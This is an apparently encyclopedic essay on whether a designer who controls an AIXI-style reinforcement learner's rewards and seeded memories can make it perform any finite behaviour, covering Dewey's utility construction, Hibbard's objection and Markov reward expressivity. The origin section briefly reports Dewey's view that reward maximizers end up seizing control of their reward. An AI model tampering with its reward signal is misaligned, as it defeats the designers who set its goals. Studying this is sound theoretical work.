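# Steering Solomonoff-induction reinforcement learners to chosen behaviour

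## The claim and the agent it is about

A reinforcement learner is an agent that receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is an idealized method of prediction. It averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Combining the two gives a theoretical agent that assumes almost nothing about its surroundings except that some program could simulate them. In April 2011 Tim Tyler, who wrote about machine intelligence in online forums, argued that a designer could make such an agent carry out any finite pattern of behaviour that does not destroy the agent. The designer would need to control the agent's reward function and its memories from before its first real action.

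### Where the claim came from

The claim grew out of an argument about a draft paper by Daniel Dewey, which compared designs for very intelligent agents. Dewey held that reward maximizers, which maximize a number they receive as part of their observations, characteristically end up seizing control of the reward. He thought utility maximizers, which score whole histories with a fixed function of their own, had no characteristic behaviour, because any agent can be written as a utility maximizer. Tyler disputed this contrast. If a designer can also get any finite behaviour out of a reward maximizer, neither design has a characteristic behaviour.

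Tyler (2011) arrived at this claim in an exchange with Curt Welch in *Learning What to Value*, a newsgroup thread named after Dewey's paper. Welch had suggested a reward function that gives a reward of 1 whenever an action matches what some chosen agent would do, and 0 otherwise. AIXI, the standard formal version of a reinforcement learner built on Solomonoff induction, would then act just like the chosen agent.

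Tyler replied with an example. Suppose there are three possible observations (A, B, C), three actions (D, E, F) and three rewards (1, 2, 3). So far the agent saw A, did D and got 1; saw B, did E and got 3; saw A, did E and got 3; and saw B, did D and got 1. Now it sees A again. A designer could write a utility function that favours D here, but a reward maximizer would most likely pick E, which earned 3 both times while D earned 1. Welch answered that the designer also sets the rewards, so a designer who wants D shouldn't have rewarded E so highly. He was less sure that this would work for every action of AIXI, but he expected a good enough learner to converge on the wanted behaviour after enough training.

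Tyler tentatively agreed on 29 April ("I *think* that is right") and added the idea of fake memories. These matter because training takes time and the agent makes mistakes during it. If a designer wrote the training into the agent's record beforehand, the agent could, in principle, behave correctly from its first real action.

In full, then, the claim is that a designer can configure the agent to give any chosen responses to any finite set of observations. Tyler called this capacity universal action. It has these parts:

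- The agent is a universal learner. It can pick up any regularity that a program can express, including (one hopes) the regularity that only one particular action pays after a given observation.
- The designer programs the reward function, the rule that fixes how much reward each action earns in each situation.
- The designer supplies seeded memories: an invented history that fills the agent's record up to the start, the moment at which real interaction begins. Tyler's word for the start was "birth". The memories go laboriously through the possible observations and show which action pays and which ones don't.
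- Everything is finite. The designer sets a limit on the length of the observation strings, and the claim covers nothing beyond it.
- Self-destructive acts are out. An agent that wrecks its own hardware produces no further actions, and AIXI is in any case a poor model of an agent that is part of the world it acts on, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove.

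Tyler's wording in the newsgroup also let the designer program the agent's "brain". A designer who can rewrite the decision procedure can write in the wanted behaviour directly, which would show nothing about reward maximizers. Tyler's restatement of the claim left out the brain, and this narrower version, in which the designer controls only rewards and memories, is the interesting one.

Tyler made this argument in a few sentences on a forum and offered no proof. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes basing agency on inference instead of reward maximization, and proves that the resulting agent can be taught to behave like any computable function. That is close to what Tyler wanted, but the proof is for an agent that imitates and doesn't by itself extend to one that maximizes expected reward.

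### Actions, observations and rewards

Hutter, who invented AIXI, divides time into cycles in his main exposition of it, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment responds with a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_k$. The environment may be deterministic or random, and its response may depend on everything that has happened so far.

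The history before cycle $k$ is the record of all earlier actions, observations and rewards, $a_1 o_1 r_1 \ldots a_{k-1} o_{k-1} r_{k-1}$. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, so it covers histories that will never occur, including ones with actions the agent would not have chosen. To evaluate a policy on a history it would not have produced, Hutter keeps the past actions fixed and uses the policy to choose actions from the current cycle onward. Evaluating a policy on seeded memories requires this method because someone other than the agent made up the actions in them.

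Hutter also assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between zero and a fixed maximum, and a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. The lifetime is finite partly because even a clear goal can lack a best policy over an endless one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a simple example, a utility function under which the agent should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step.

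The reward comes from outside the agent. AIXI's definition doesn't include a reward function, so "programming the reward function" has to mean setting the rule by which the environment gives rewards. AIXI can't read that rule. As Tyler noted in the thread, when the critic (the part that hands out rewards) belongs to the environment, the agent has to infer its goal from the reward signal. At the start, the agent's only evidence about that signal is its memories, which is why the claim depends on them.

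Tyler meant "any finite sequence of actions" to include policies, which choose each action based on what the agent has seen, as well as fixed sequences such as left, left, right. In a world with two actions and two observations that lasts three cycles, there are $2^3 = 8$ fixed sequences. A policy for that world can be written as a table with one entry for the first action, two for the second (one per observation) and four for the third. That makes seven entries, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible policies. At ten cycles there are 1,024 fixed sequences and $2^{1023}$ policies. Every fixed sequence is also a policy that takes the same actions whatever the agent sees, so a designer who can produce any policy can produce any fixed sequence.

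Tyler's claim is about the tables, since he spoke of actions "in response to specified finite sense data". The target function is the table the designer has in mind, or a finite program that computes it. It maps each string of observations to the action the designer wants, and takes no other input. A policy in the full sense may also depend on past rewards and the agent's own past actions. The designer wants an agent whose policy agrees with the target function from the start, whatever the rewards turn out to be.

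Finite memories can still be too long for anyone to write down, though, as they would be if they went through all possible camera images one by one. Hutter considers an agent that exchanges about $2^{16}$ bits with its environment per cycle and lives for at most $2^{32}$ cycles. This allows $2^{65536}$ different action-percept pairs, and he remarks that the lifetime is far too short for every possible input to occur even once.

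### Short programs and the universal prior

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it needs some initial weighting of the possibilities. AIXI's weighting comes from program length.

Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, which is to say a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

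$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Changing $U$ shifts these values by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

Suppose the data so far are the ten bits 0101010101. A repeating program that prints 01 forever and a switching program that prints 01 five times and then only 1s both fit these bits. Say the repeating program is 20 bits long and the switching program 32 (invented figures, since the true lengths depend on the machine). Solomonoff's rule gives each program the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so the repeating program weighs $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as much. If these were the only candidates, the next bit would be 0 with probability 4096/4097, or about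 99.98%. This preference comes entirely from the prior, and it lasts until the eleventh bit rules out one of the programs.

With all programs included, the probability of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star stands for any continuation. Hutter gives an equivalent description, in which $\xi(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ when its program is a sequence of fair coin flips.

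There is a good reason to call a predictor of this kind universal. For any infinite sequence that some program can print, Hutter derives a cap on the total error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(x_{1:\infty})$$

Each term is the square of one minus the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came. For a sequence with a 20-bit program, the right-hand side is about 6.9. Each bit to which the predictor gave a probability below one half adds more than a quarter to the sum, so there can be at most 27 such bits in the infinite sequence. After the last of them, the predictor always gives the correct next bit a probability of at least one half.

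For an agent, the candidates are environment programs, which take in actions and output percepts. The universal prior covers all computable environments and gives each program $q$ weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so environments with shorter programs get more weight. The agent learns by ruling out environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares it to an ideal scientist who starts with every possible environment as a hypothesis, keeps only those compatible with the data, and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

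### AIXI's rule for choosing an action

AIXI joins this prior to planning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has the compact definition: average all the candidate environments into one mixture, weighted by the prior, and AIXI is the policy that does best in the mixture. Written out with environments as programs, in notation close to that of Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to AIXI and its variants, the action in cycle $k$ is

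$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl(r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The expression is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every environment program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Some of those percepts have already been observed, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts the history. The sum is, up to a constant factor, the probability of one particular future.

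The bracket contains only the rewards from the present cycle, $k$, to the end of the agent's life. Earlier rewards, real or invented, therefore influence AIXI only as evidence about which programs remain consistent with its history.

The formula then alternates sums and maxima. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. They must alternate in time order because a later action may depend on the percepts that arrive before it. Finally, $\arg\max$ selects the first action of the best plan. AIXI performs it, receives the next percept and repeats the calculation. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) uses the same rule with a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the further away they are.

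To apply the rule to Tyler's short record, suppose one cycle remains, the agent has just seen A, and only two environment programs fit the four recorded steps. The steady program always gives a reward of 3 for E and 1 for D. The switching program does the same for four steps, then swaps the rewards, and is 12 bits longer. The weights are again 4,096 to 1 in favour of the steady program. The expected reward of E is $(4096 \times 3 + 1 \times 1)/4097 \approx 2.9995$, and that of D is $(4096 \times 1 + 1 \times 3)/4097 \approx 1.0005$. AIXI therefore picks E, as Tyler said a reward maximizer would. If the rewards in the record were reversed, the same calculation would favour D.

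Unless actions tie for best, AIXI's next action depends only on the prior, the history and the number of cycles left. A designer who is not allowed to change the prior therefore has to work through the history. Even the reward function affects the agent only through the rewards recorded there.

As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is "optimal" in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In a particular environment, another agent may well do better. AIXI's guarantee for action is also weaker than its guarantee for prediction. Hutter shows that its predictions converge on the truth in any computable environment, but he adds that this isn't enough to make its behaviour converge on that of an agent who knew the environment from the outset. Aslanides explains that AIXI learns in the long run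 how good its own policy is, but in some environments it explores too little to find the best one. "Universal learner" therefore describes the predictor inside AIXI better than it describes AIXI itself. Seeded memories might help with the lack of exploration, since they can show the results of actions that the agent would never have tried.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

No computer can carry out the rule. Kolmogorov complexity is itself uncomputable. Finding shorter programs that output $x$ gives better upper bounds on $K(x)$, but no general procedure can confirm that the latest program is the shortest. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that the universal prior and AIXI are both incomputable, which is why practical approximations have become a research area.

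Hutter constructed a computable version of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, which he proves superior to any other agent limited to computation time $t$ and program length $l$. Its computation time is of order $t \cdot 2^l$, so even a 100-bit limit on program length multiplies $t$ by about $10^{30}$. A more practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses only a narrow class of predictive models and replaces exhaustive planning with random sampling of possible futures. When the newsgroup thread turned to the difficulty of computing Solomonoff induction, Tyler pointed to Levin search as a computable substitute and conceded that nobody yet had an efficient one.

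AIXI therefore defines what an ideal reinforcement learner would do with unlimited computation, and Tyler's claim is about this ideal. An experiment with an approximate agent could illustrate the claim or cast doubt on it, but settling it would take a proof.

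## Which behaviours a reward or utility function can single out

Tyler's claim about reward maximizers has a counterpart for utility maximizers that is much easier to prove. Dewey proved it in a few lines of a draft, using the term "O-maximizers" for utility maximizers.

### Dewey's construction

Take any agent $A$ that responds to each history with a definite action. Write $h_{<n}$ for the history before cycle $n$, so that $A$'s action in that cycle is $A(h_{<n})$. For a complete history $h$ of $m$ cycles, Dewey's utility function is

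$$U_A(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_n = A(h_{<n}) \text{ for every } n \le m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that maximizes $U_A$ copies $A$. Suppose it has copied $A$ up to cycle $k$. Whatever the environment returns, the finished history will score 1 if the agent takes $A$'s action now and in every later cycle, and 0 if it takes any other action now. So $A$'s action is the only best choice in cycle $k$, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle. The agent would copy $A$ whatever it believed about the environment, whether it had the universal prior or a badly mistaken one.

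The all-or-nothing scoring has a weakness, though it didn't matter for Dewey's purpose. After one departure from $A$, every possible future scores 0, all actions tie, and the function no longer favours anything. A maximizer with a clean record never gets into this position, but one that starts with an invented history might, because seeded memories would normally include wrong actions as well as right ones. A designer can fix this by counting matches:

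$$U'_A(h) = \sum_{n=1}^{m} \bigl[a_n = A(h_{<n})\bigr]$$

The bracket is 1 if the action matches $A$'s and 0 otherwise. Each further departure now lowers the utility by exactly one point, so $A$'s action is the best choice after any history. This is the rule Welch suggested in the newsgroup, written as a utility function.

Both functions take the agent's own actions as input, which Dewey's construction allows because AIXI's histories include actions. Without this input, the construction fails. If an agent's camera points at a wall and nothing the agent does changes what it sees, every policy leads to the same observations, so a function of observations alone must give every policy the same score. If actions do affect observations, a designer can favour an action through its effects, but whether this works depends on the environment and on what the agent expects of it.

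$A$ must also be a function of the history, so that the same history always gives the same action. Dewey's claim that any agent can take this form is too strong, because an agent that tosses a coin internally can act differently after the same history. Tyler's version was about computable agents, for which $U_A$ is also computable.

The version of Dewey's paper published at the AGI-11 conference leaves the construction out. The passage survives because people quoted it in forum arguments.

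### Hibbard's translation and Dewey's reply

By 30 April 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected that a utility maximizer is just a reward maximizer with an unusual payment schedule. In Dewey's draft, utility attaches to outcomes, and a finished history makes each outcome $w$ more or less probable. Hibbard set the reward in the last cycle to the expected utility of the outcome, and every earlier reward to zero:

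$$r_m = \sum_w U(w)\,P(w \mid h), \qquad r_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i < m$$

The total reward for a lifetime then equals the expected utility of its history, so the two agents would rank all plans the same way. Hibbard asked whether any behaviour characteristic of reward maximizers must therefore also be characteristic of utility maximizers.

Dewey replied that rewards are part of the agent's observations and come from the environment, so defining $r_m$ to equal a formula does not make an agent a reward maximizer.

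Hibbard's algebra and Dewey's point about AIXI are both correct. A utility maximizer can apply its formula to any future it evaluates. AIXI has to take its rewards from its environment programs, and only some of those output Hibbard's sum as the reward in the last cycle. A designer could build a device that delivered this sum, and the reward would then come from the environment, as Dewey required, but the agent still wouldn't have the device's formula.

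Hibbard's schedule is also about the worst one for an agent that has to learn the formula, because the agent sees only zeros before the one reward that matters. Very short programs fit this record by giving zero reward whatever the agent does, and nothing in the record favours the programs that give the right final reward. Seeded memories couldn't supply an example of that reward either, since a lifetime has only one last cycle. A learner therefore needs rewards that arrive at the right times and add up to the right total.

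### Three meanings of "programmed reward function"

Much of the disagreement came from the phrase "programmed reward function", which can mean at least three things:

- A function the agent already knows. The agent can evaluate it on any imagined future, so it is uncertain only about what will follow its actions. Dewey's construction then works unchanged, and seeded memories are unnecessary.
- A device in the world. The designer builds something that monitors the agent and sends it a number, and the agent has to predict future numbers from past ones. This is AIXI's position.
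- A critic inside the machine. A component in the same box as the part that chooses actions calculates the reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) draws a related distinction between subjective goals, where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective goals, where an outside observer supplies it. In the objective case, the designer may observe more than the agent does, and may also observe the agent's actions. A device that rewards matching actions must be able to observe those actions.

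Tyler thought it made some difference whether the critic was inside the machine, because a designer who puts it there can wire in the goal along with the machinery for maximizing expected utility. Welch thought it made none. He argued that any utility maximizer actually built must contain hardware that calculates the value, so one can always describe it as two machines, one that calculates a number and another that chooses actions to maximize it. Dewey answered that a utility maximizer evaluates futures with the function it has now, rather than trying to raise the number that its calculator will output later.

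In Dewey's answer, how the critic is connected to the planner matters more than where it is located. If the planner can send the critic an imagined future and get a score back, the critic is a known function, even if it runs on its own chip. If the planner receives the critic's output only after acting, the critic is a device whose output the planner must learn to predict, and the physical distance between them makes little difference.

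Tyler's claim is interesting only for the device. If the function were known, the agent would just be a utility maximizer and would have no use for the false memories Tyler asked for.

### Is the construction trivial?

In a later forum argument about whether people have utility functions, Tyler cited Dewey's construction as proof that every computable agent has one. A critic called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The critic said the function could be calculated only in hindsight, so the agent couldn't use it to choose and an observer couldn't use it to predict. The critic added that the supposed maximizer runs a copy of $A$, labels $A$'s choice with a 1, and then performs that choice. The labelling doesn't change the action, and the machine still needs $A$ to choose it.

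Tyler had no objection to the machine containing a simulated copy of $A$. "Utility maximizer" here meant only that the machine assigned a utility to each possible action and took the action with the highest. The construction was designed to include the labelling that the critic called irrelevant, because without it the machine would not be a utility maximizer and the proof would fail.

The charge of hindsight seems wrong, because anyone who has $A$'s program can calculate $U_A$ for a history that hasn't happened yet by running $A$ on each part of it. The rest of the objection is sound, and Kolmogorov complexity makes it more precise. Adding a short routine that compares actions turns a program for $A$ into a program for $U_A$. Conversely, one can use a program for $U_A$ to find what $A$ would do after any history that $A$ could have produced, by trying each action in turn and looking for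 a continuation that scores 1. For a given lifetime, then, describing $U_A$ takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour, whereas a goal such as winning at chess is useful to know because it is far shorter than a list of good moves for every position.

Bowling and colleagues similarly object to defining goals as desired behaviours. Under such a definition, the only thing left for an agent to compute is the policy that defines its goal, perhaps in a different form, and they think intelligence must involve more than this.

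None of this refutes Dewey. He needed only to show that a matching utility maximizer exists for every $A$, and a trivial proof is enough for that. The objection also has less force against the reward maximizer in Tyler's claim, because the target function there is in the reward device and the agent has to learn it from its record, which is not a matter of labelling.

### Circular preferences

Another forum exchange produced a candidate for behaviour that no utility function could yield. In each round the world offers one of three pairs at random: apple or banana, banana or cherry, cherry or apple. The agent always takes the apple from the first pair, the banana from the second and the cherry from the third. (The original used the letters A, B and C.)

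If utility depends only on which fruit the agent takes, the counterexample succeeds. It would require

$$U(\text{apple}) > U(\text{banana}) > U(\text{cherry}) > U(\text{apple}),$$

and no three numbers satisfy this. Letting the function remember the fruit from earlier rounds doesn't help. In the last round the earlier fruit is the same whichever pair comes up, so the same impossible chain of inequalities reappears.

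If utility may also depend on the offer, a utility function can produce this behaviour. There are six cases, two for each pair, and the behaviour requires three inequalities that share no terms: apple above banana in the first pair, banana above cherry in the second, and cherry above apple in the third. A designer can assign 1 to each of the three preferred choices and 0 to the other three. The critic granted this but repeated the triviality objection, saying that the function then contained the agent's decision rule. Tyler replied that a function restricted to outputs can't even express the wish for a jam sandwich after a peanut butter one.

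Transitivity requires anyone who prefers one thing to a second, and the second to a third, to prefer the first to the third. This doesn't rule out this agent, because the principle applies to whatever is being ranked. A function of histories treats taking an apple instead of a banana and taking an apple instead of a cherry as different things, so the agent's preferences aren't circular. But if a designer's reward device can detect only what ends up in the basket, no setting of it would produce the circular behaviour.

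### Rewards that depend only on the present

The reward in the fruit example depends only on the current offer and the current choice. Researchers call a reward Markov if, like this one, it depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes Markov rewards, usually in a Markov decision process, an environment where the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

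In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can convey to a learner with Markov reward functions. The designer can specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length). A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the highest expected total reward from the starting state and every other policy earns less. For each of the three kinds of task, they proved that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward function expresses the task.

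One of their examples resembles the logical operation "exclusive or". There are two states and two actions, and Bob should take one action in one state and the other action in the other state, either way round. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. It is easiest to see the problem if the world simply alternates between the states whatever Bob does. Each policy's value is then a contribution from the first state plus a contribution from the second, so

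$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If the two acceptable policies both have the highest possible value, the two unacceptable ones must have it as well. Suppose the highest possible value is 5, and $V_{12}$ and $V_{21}$ are both 5. Then $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$ add up to 10, and neither can exceed 5, so both are 5.

Abel and colleagues give another example on a grid, where the task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. The agent's position doesn't show which way it has been moving, and no Markov reward ranks these four policies above every policy that mixes directions.

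Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, in small worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the fraction fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It uses linear programming and compares the acceptable policies only with their "fringe", the policies that differ from one of them in a single action.

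This affects Tyler's designer less than one might think, because the designer wants one particular policy and isn't trying to convey a set or an ordering. If Alice would be happy with "always move north", she can simply reward moving north. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to do this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, using a reward of +1 if the action matches the policy and −1 if it doesn't. This is Welch's rule with a penalty in place of the zero.

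The recipe has one exception, which Abel and colleagues also describe. No reward can rank one policy above another if the two differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, because their values are then equal. The designer loses nothing, since both policies produce exactly the same behaviour.

Choosing a reward function is harder if Alice doesn't know which environment Bob will be in. Abel and colleagues show that each of several environments may have a Markov reward function that expresses a given task, even though no single one expresses it in all of them. Rewarding the action itself avoids this problem as long as Alice wants the same policy in every environment, because the reward doesn't depend on the action's consequences.

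Tyler's designer is limited mainly by the reward's memory. A target function can give a different action for every string of observations, but a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action cannot always single out that behaviour. For example, it cannot single out pressing left at the first red light and right at the second, because it gives the same rewards at both. If the agent's actions don't affect what it sees, such a reward can single out only $2^3 = 8$ of the 128 policies in the earlier three-cycle example, because there is one free choice before any observation has arrived and one for each possible latest observation.

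### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Abel and colleagues excluded history-based rewards by assumption, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with length that such rewards may be unreasonable to learn. AIXI's framework has no such restriction, since its environments can depend on everything that has happened so far.

Bowling and colleagues work out what this freedom allows. Their subject is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004 and which holds that maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal can represent all goals and purposes. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and begin with four axioms from the decision theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

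- Completeness: for any two distributions, the goal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Independence: mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one distribution is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

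A goal that satisfies these axioms corresponds to a utility function $u$ over histories, and the goal always prefers the distribution with the higher expected utility. A suitable reward is then easy to write down. After history $h$, the reward for the next step $t$ (one observation and one action) is the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Over a lifetime the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the utility of the finished history minus a constant.

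As a simple test case, let $u$ be Dewey's function, which is 1 for as long as the record agrees with $A$ and 0 from the first departure on. The agent then receives 0 for each step on which it copies $A$, −1 for its first departure and 0 for everything afterwards. Hutter's framework has no negative rewards, but adding 1 to every reward solves that, since over a fixed lifetime it adds the same total to every history. If $u$ instead counts matches, the formula gives a reward of 1 for each matching action, which is Welch's rule again. These rewards rank complete histories just as Hibbard's last-cycle reward would, but each one arrives at the step it is for, which is a large advantage for an agent that has to learn the rule.

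Bowling and colleagues warn that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history, because this can require perfect memory. Tyler's claim covers only finite tables, so the memory needed is finite. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a standard way to supply that memory with a reward machine, a small automaton that stores just enough to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. In the paper's mining example, the reward is 1 if the agent reaches the marketplace after collecting gold, 1.1 if it collected platinum, and 0 if it breaks the prescribed order or steps on a trap. A reward machine for a target function needs at most one internal state for each string of observations, which means at most 7 states in the three-cycle example and 1,023 at ten cycles.

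Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, that marks out the goals for which no memory is necessary. They prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. The utility of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ then has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The first step can shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order. The "exclusive or" task needs a reversal, because action 2 is right in the second state after action 1 in the first, and wrong after action 2. It therefore violates the fifth axiom. As Bowling and colleagues report, later work resolved this example by adding the missing information to the state.

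These theorems are about expressing a complete ranking, which is more than Tyler's designer needs. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that cares about variance as well as the average. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1. If variance matters enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward based on the current state alone will produce this behaviour. A designer who wants only the behaviour, however the agent would rank the alternatives, can use a history-based reward that favours choosing the opposite.

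More recent work has mostly added to the list of goals that Markov rewards can't express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the completeness axiom, since a person might consider happiness and justice incomparable. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling's theorem given its assumptions, but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis was not designed to capture. None of these arguments undermines Tyler's claim, because the designer has a finite table of wanted actions, and "more matches are better" is a complete and consistent preference.

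*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats the designer's reward function as a notation whose meaning is a preference over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they lead to the same preference. The survey lists several notations that express more than Markov reward does, including temporal logic and programs that produce rewards. It adds that representations with the same meaning can differ in how efficiently an agent learns from them. Hibbard's reward in the last cycle and Welch's reward for every match differ in this way.

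### Why rewards can't make an agent randomize

Random behaviour is out of reach even for history-based rewards. Suppose that action D leads to an expected total reward of 2 and action E to an expected total of 1. Tossing a fair coin between them gives 1.5, which is worse than simply choosing D. In general, an agent that chooses D with probability $p$ can expect

$$p\,V(D) + (1-p)\,V(E),$$

and this is never more than the larger of the two values. It equals the larger value only if the agent always takes the better action or if the two actions tie. In a tie, every value of $p$ does equally well, including 0 and 1, so the reward still doesn't favour a fair coin over a fixed choice.

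The argument extends to whole policies. An agent that randomizes at each step behaves just like one that picks a complete deterministic policy at random before it starts. Its expected reward is therefore an average over deterministic policies (128 of them in the three-cycle example), and the best of these does at least as well as the average. This remains true if the reward depends on more of the history, because the reward still depends on the actions the agent took, not on the probabilities with which it might have taken others. In AIXI's framework the environment receives only actions. The argument would fail in an environment that could inspect the agent's program and base rewards on those probabilities.

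Tyler's claim is about definite responses to definite observations, so it doesn't need randomness. A designer can make actions look random by specifying a fixed, irregular sequence. To make them truly random, the designer can put a coin in the environment and show the agent each toss as an observation. The target function can then assign one action to heads and another to tails, so the agent's actions will be as random as the coin.

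## How seeded memories would produce the chosen behaviour

Tyler described what the seeded memories should show but gave no procedure for writing them. The procedure below is a reconstruction based on his description, Welch's reward rule and Hutter's results about AIXI.

### The procedure

1. Choose a target function $f$ that gives an action for every string of at most $L$ observations.
2. Build a reward device that compares each action with $f$ and pays 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
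3. Divide the agent's life into episodes of $L$ steps, and attach a marker to the first observation of each episode.
4. Write a seeded history of many episodes. Invent the observations and actions, include wrong actions as well as right ones, and enter the rewards that the device would have paid.
5. Start the agent at the beginning of a new episode, with the device switched on.

An agent has only one life, so without the marker the record would contain a single string of observations that grows by one at each step. It could then show the right response to only one string of each length. The marker starts a new string in every episode. Hutter discusses environments of this kind, such as a series of independent chess games, and thinks guarantees for AIXI are probably easier to prove there. AIXI doesn't know in advance that the episodes are independent, so it has to learn that from the memories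 too.

The device gives a reward of only 0 or 1, which Hutter reads as "error" and "correct". In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) showed that restricting rewards to these two values doesn't hold back a Bayesian learner in the long run. Catt's conversion replaces each reward $r$ between 0 and 1 with a random reward that is 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise, which keeps the expected reward the same. A reward of 0.7, for example, becomes a 70% chance of 1. Catt then proved that a mixture over the converted environments is still dominant, meaning it assigns any history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any single environment in the class assigns it. Convergence to the true environment depends on this property.

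The conversion can still lose information. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, ½ or 1, and the size of later rewards depends on which it was. A single binary symbol can't distinguish three cases, so no conversion preserves the exact value of every policy in every environment. Catt defines a second conversion that does preserve exact values when neither the environment nor the policy depends on past rewards. Tyler's designer meets both conditions because the device and the target function depend only on observations and actions, and the designer has no finer rewards to convert anyway.

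Sending a finer reward as several bits over successive cycles would create its own problem. An agent that adds up its rewards without discounting would prefer 011 (three in binary) to 100 (four), because 011 has more ones.

### Why the memories must include mistakes

If every seeded action is right, every seeded reward is 1, and a very short program that gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does fits them all. If it takes 50 bits to describe $f$, this program outweighs the designer's rule by a factor of about $2^{50}$. Under this program all actions are equally good, so the agent learns nothing from the memories about which one to choose. Including a single wrong action with a reward of 0 in the memories rules the program out.

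The same problem shows up in the general theory. Let $\mu$ be the environment that would have produced the memories and would carry on in the same way after the start. It doesn't matter to the theory that nothing did produce them, as long as $\mu$ is computable. Solomonoff's error bound has a more general form that also covers random environments. For binary data, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\xi(0\mid h_{<t})-\mu(0\mid h_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

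up to an additive constant. The expectation is over histories that $\mu$ produces, and $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the true environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, put the speed of learning another way. If a predictor that already knows $\mu$ makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's predictor can expect $E + O(\sqrt{E})$.

A similar bound holds when an agent acts, no matter who chose the actions, but it covers only predictions along the history that occurs. To choose well, AIXI must also predict the results of the actions it doesn't take. Hutter points out that its choices converge on the best ones only if these predictions converge too, and that in some relevant environments they may not.

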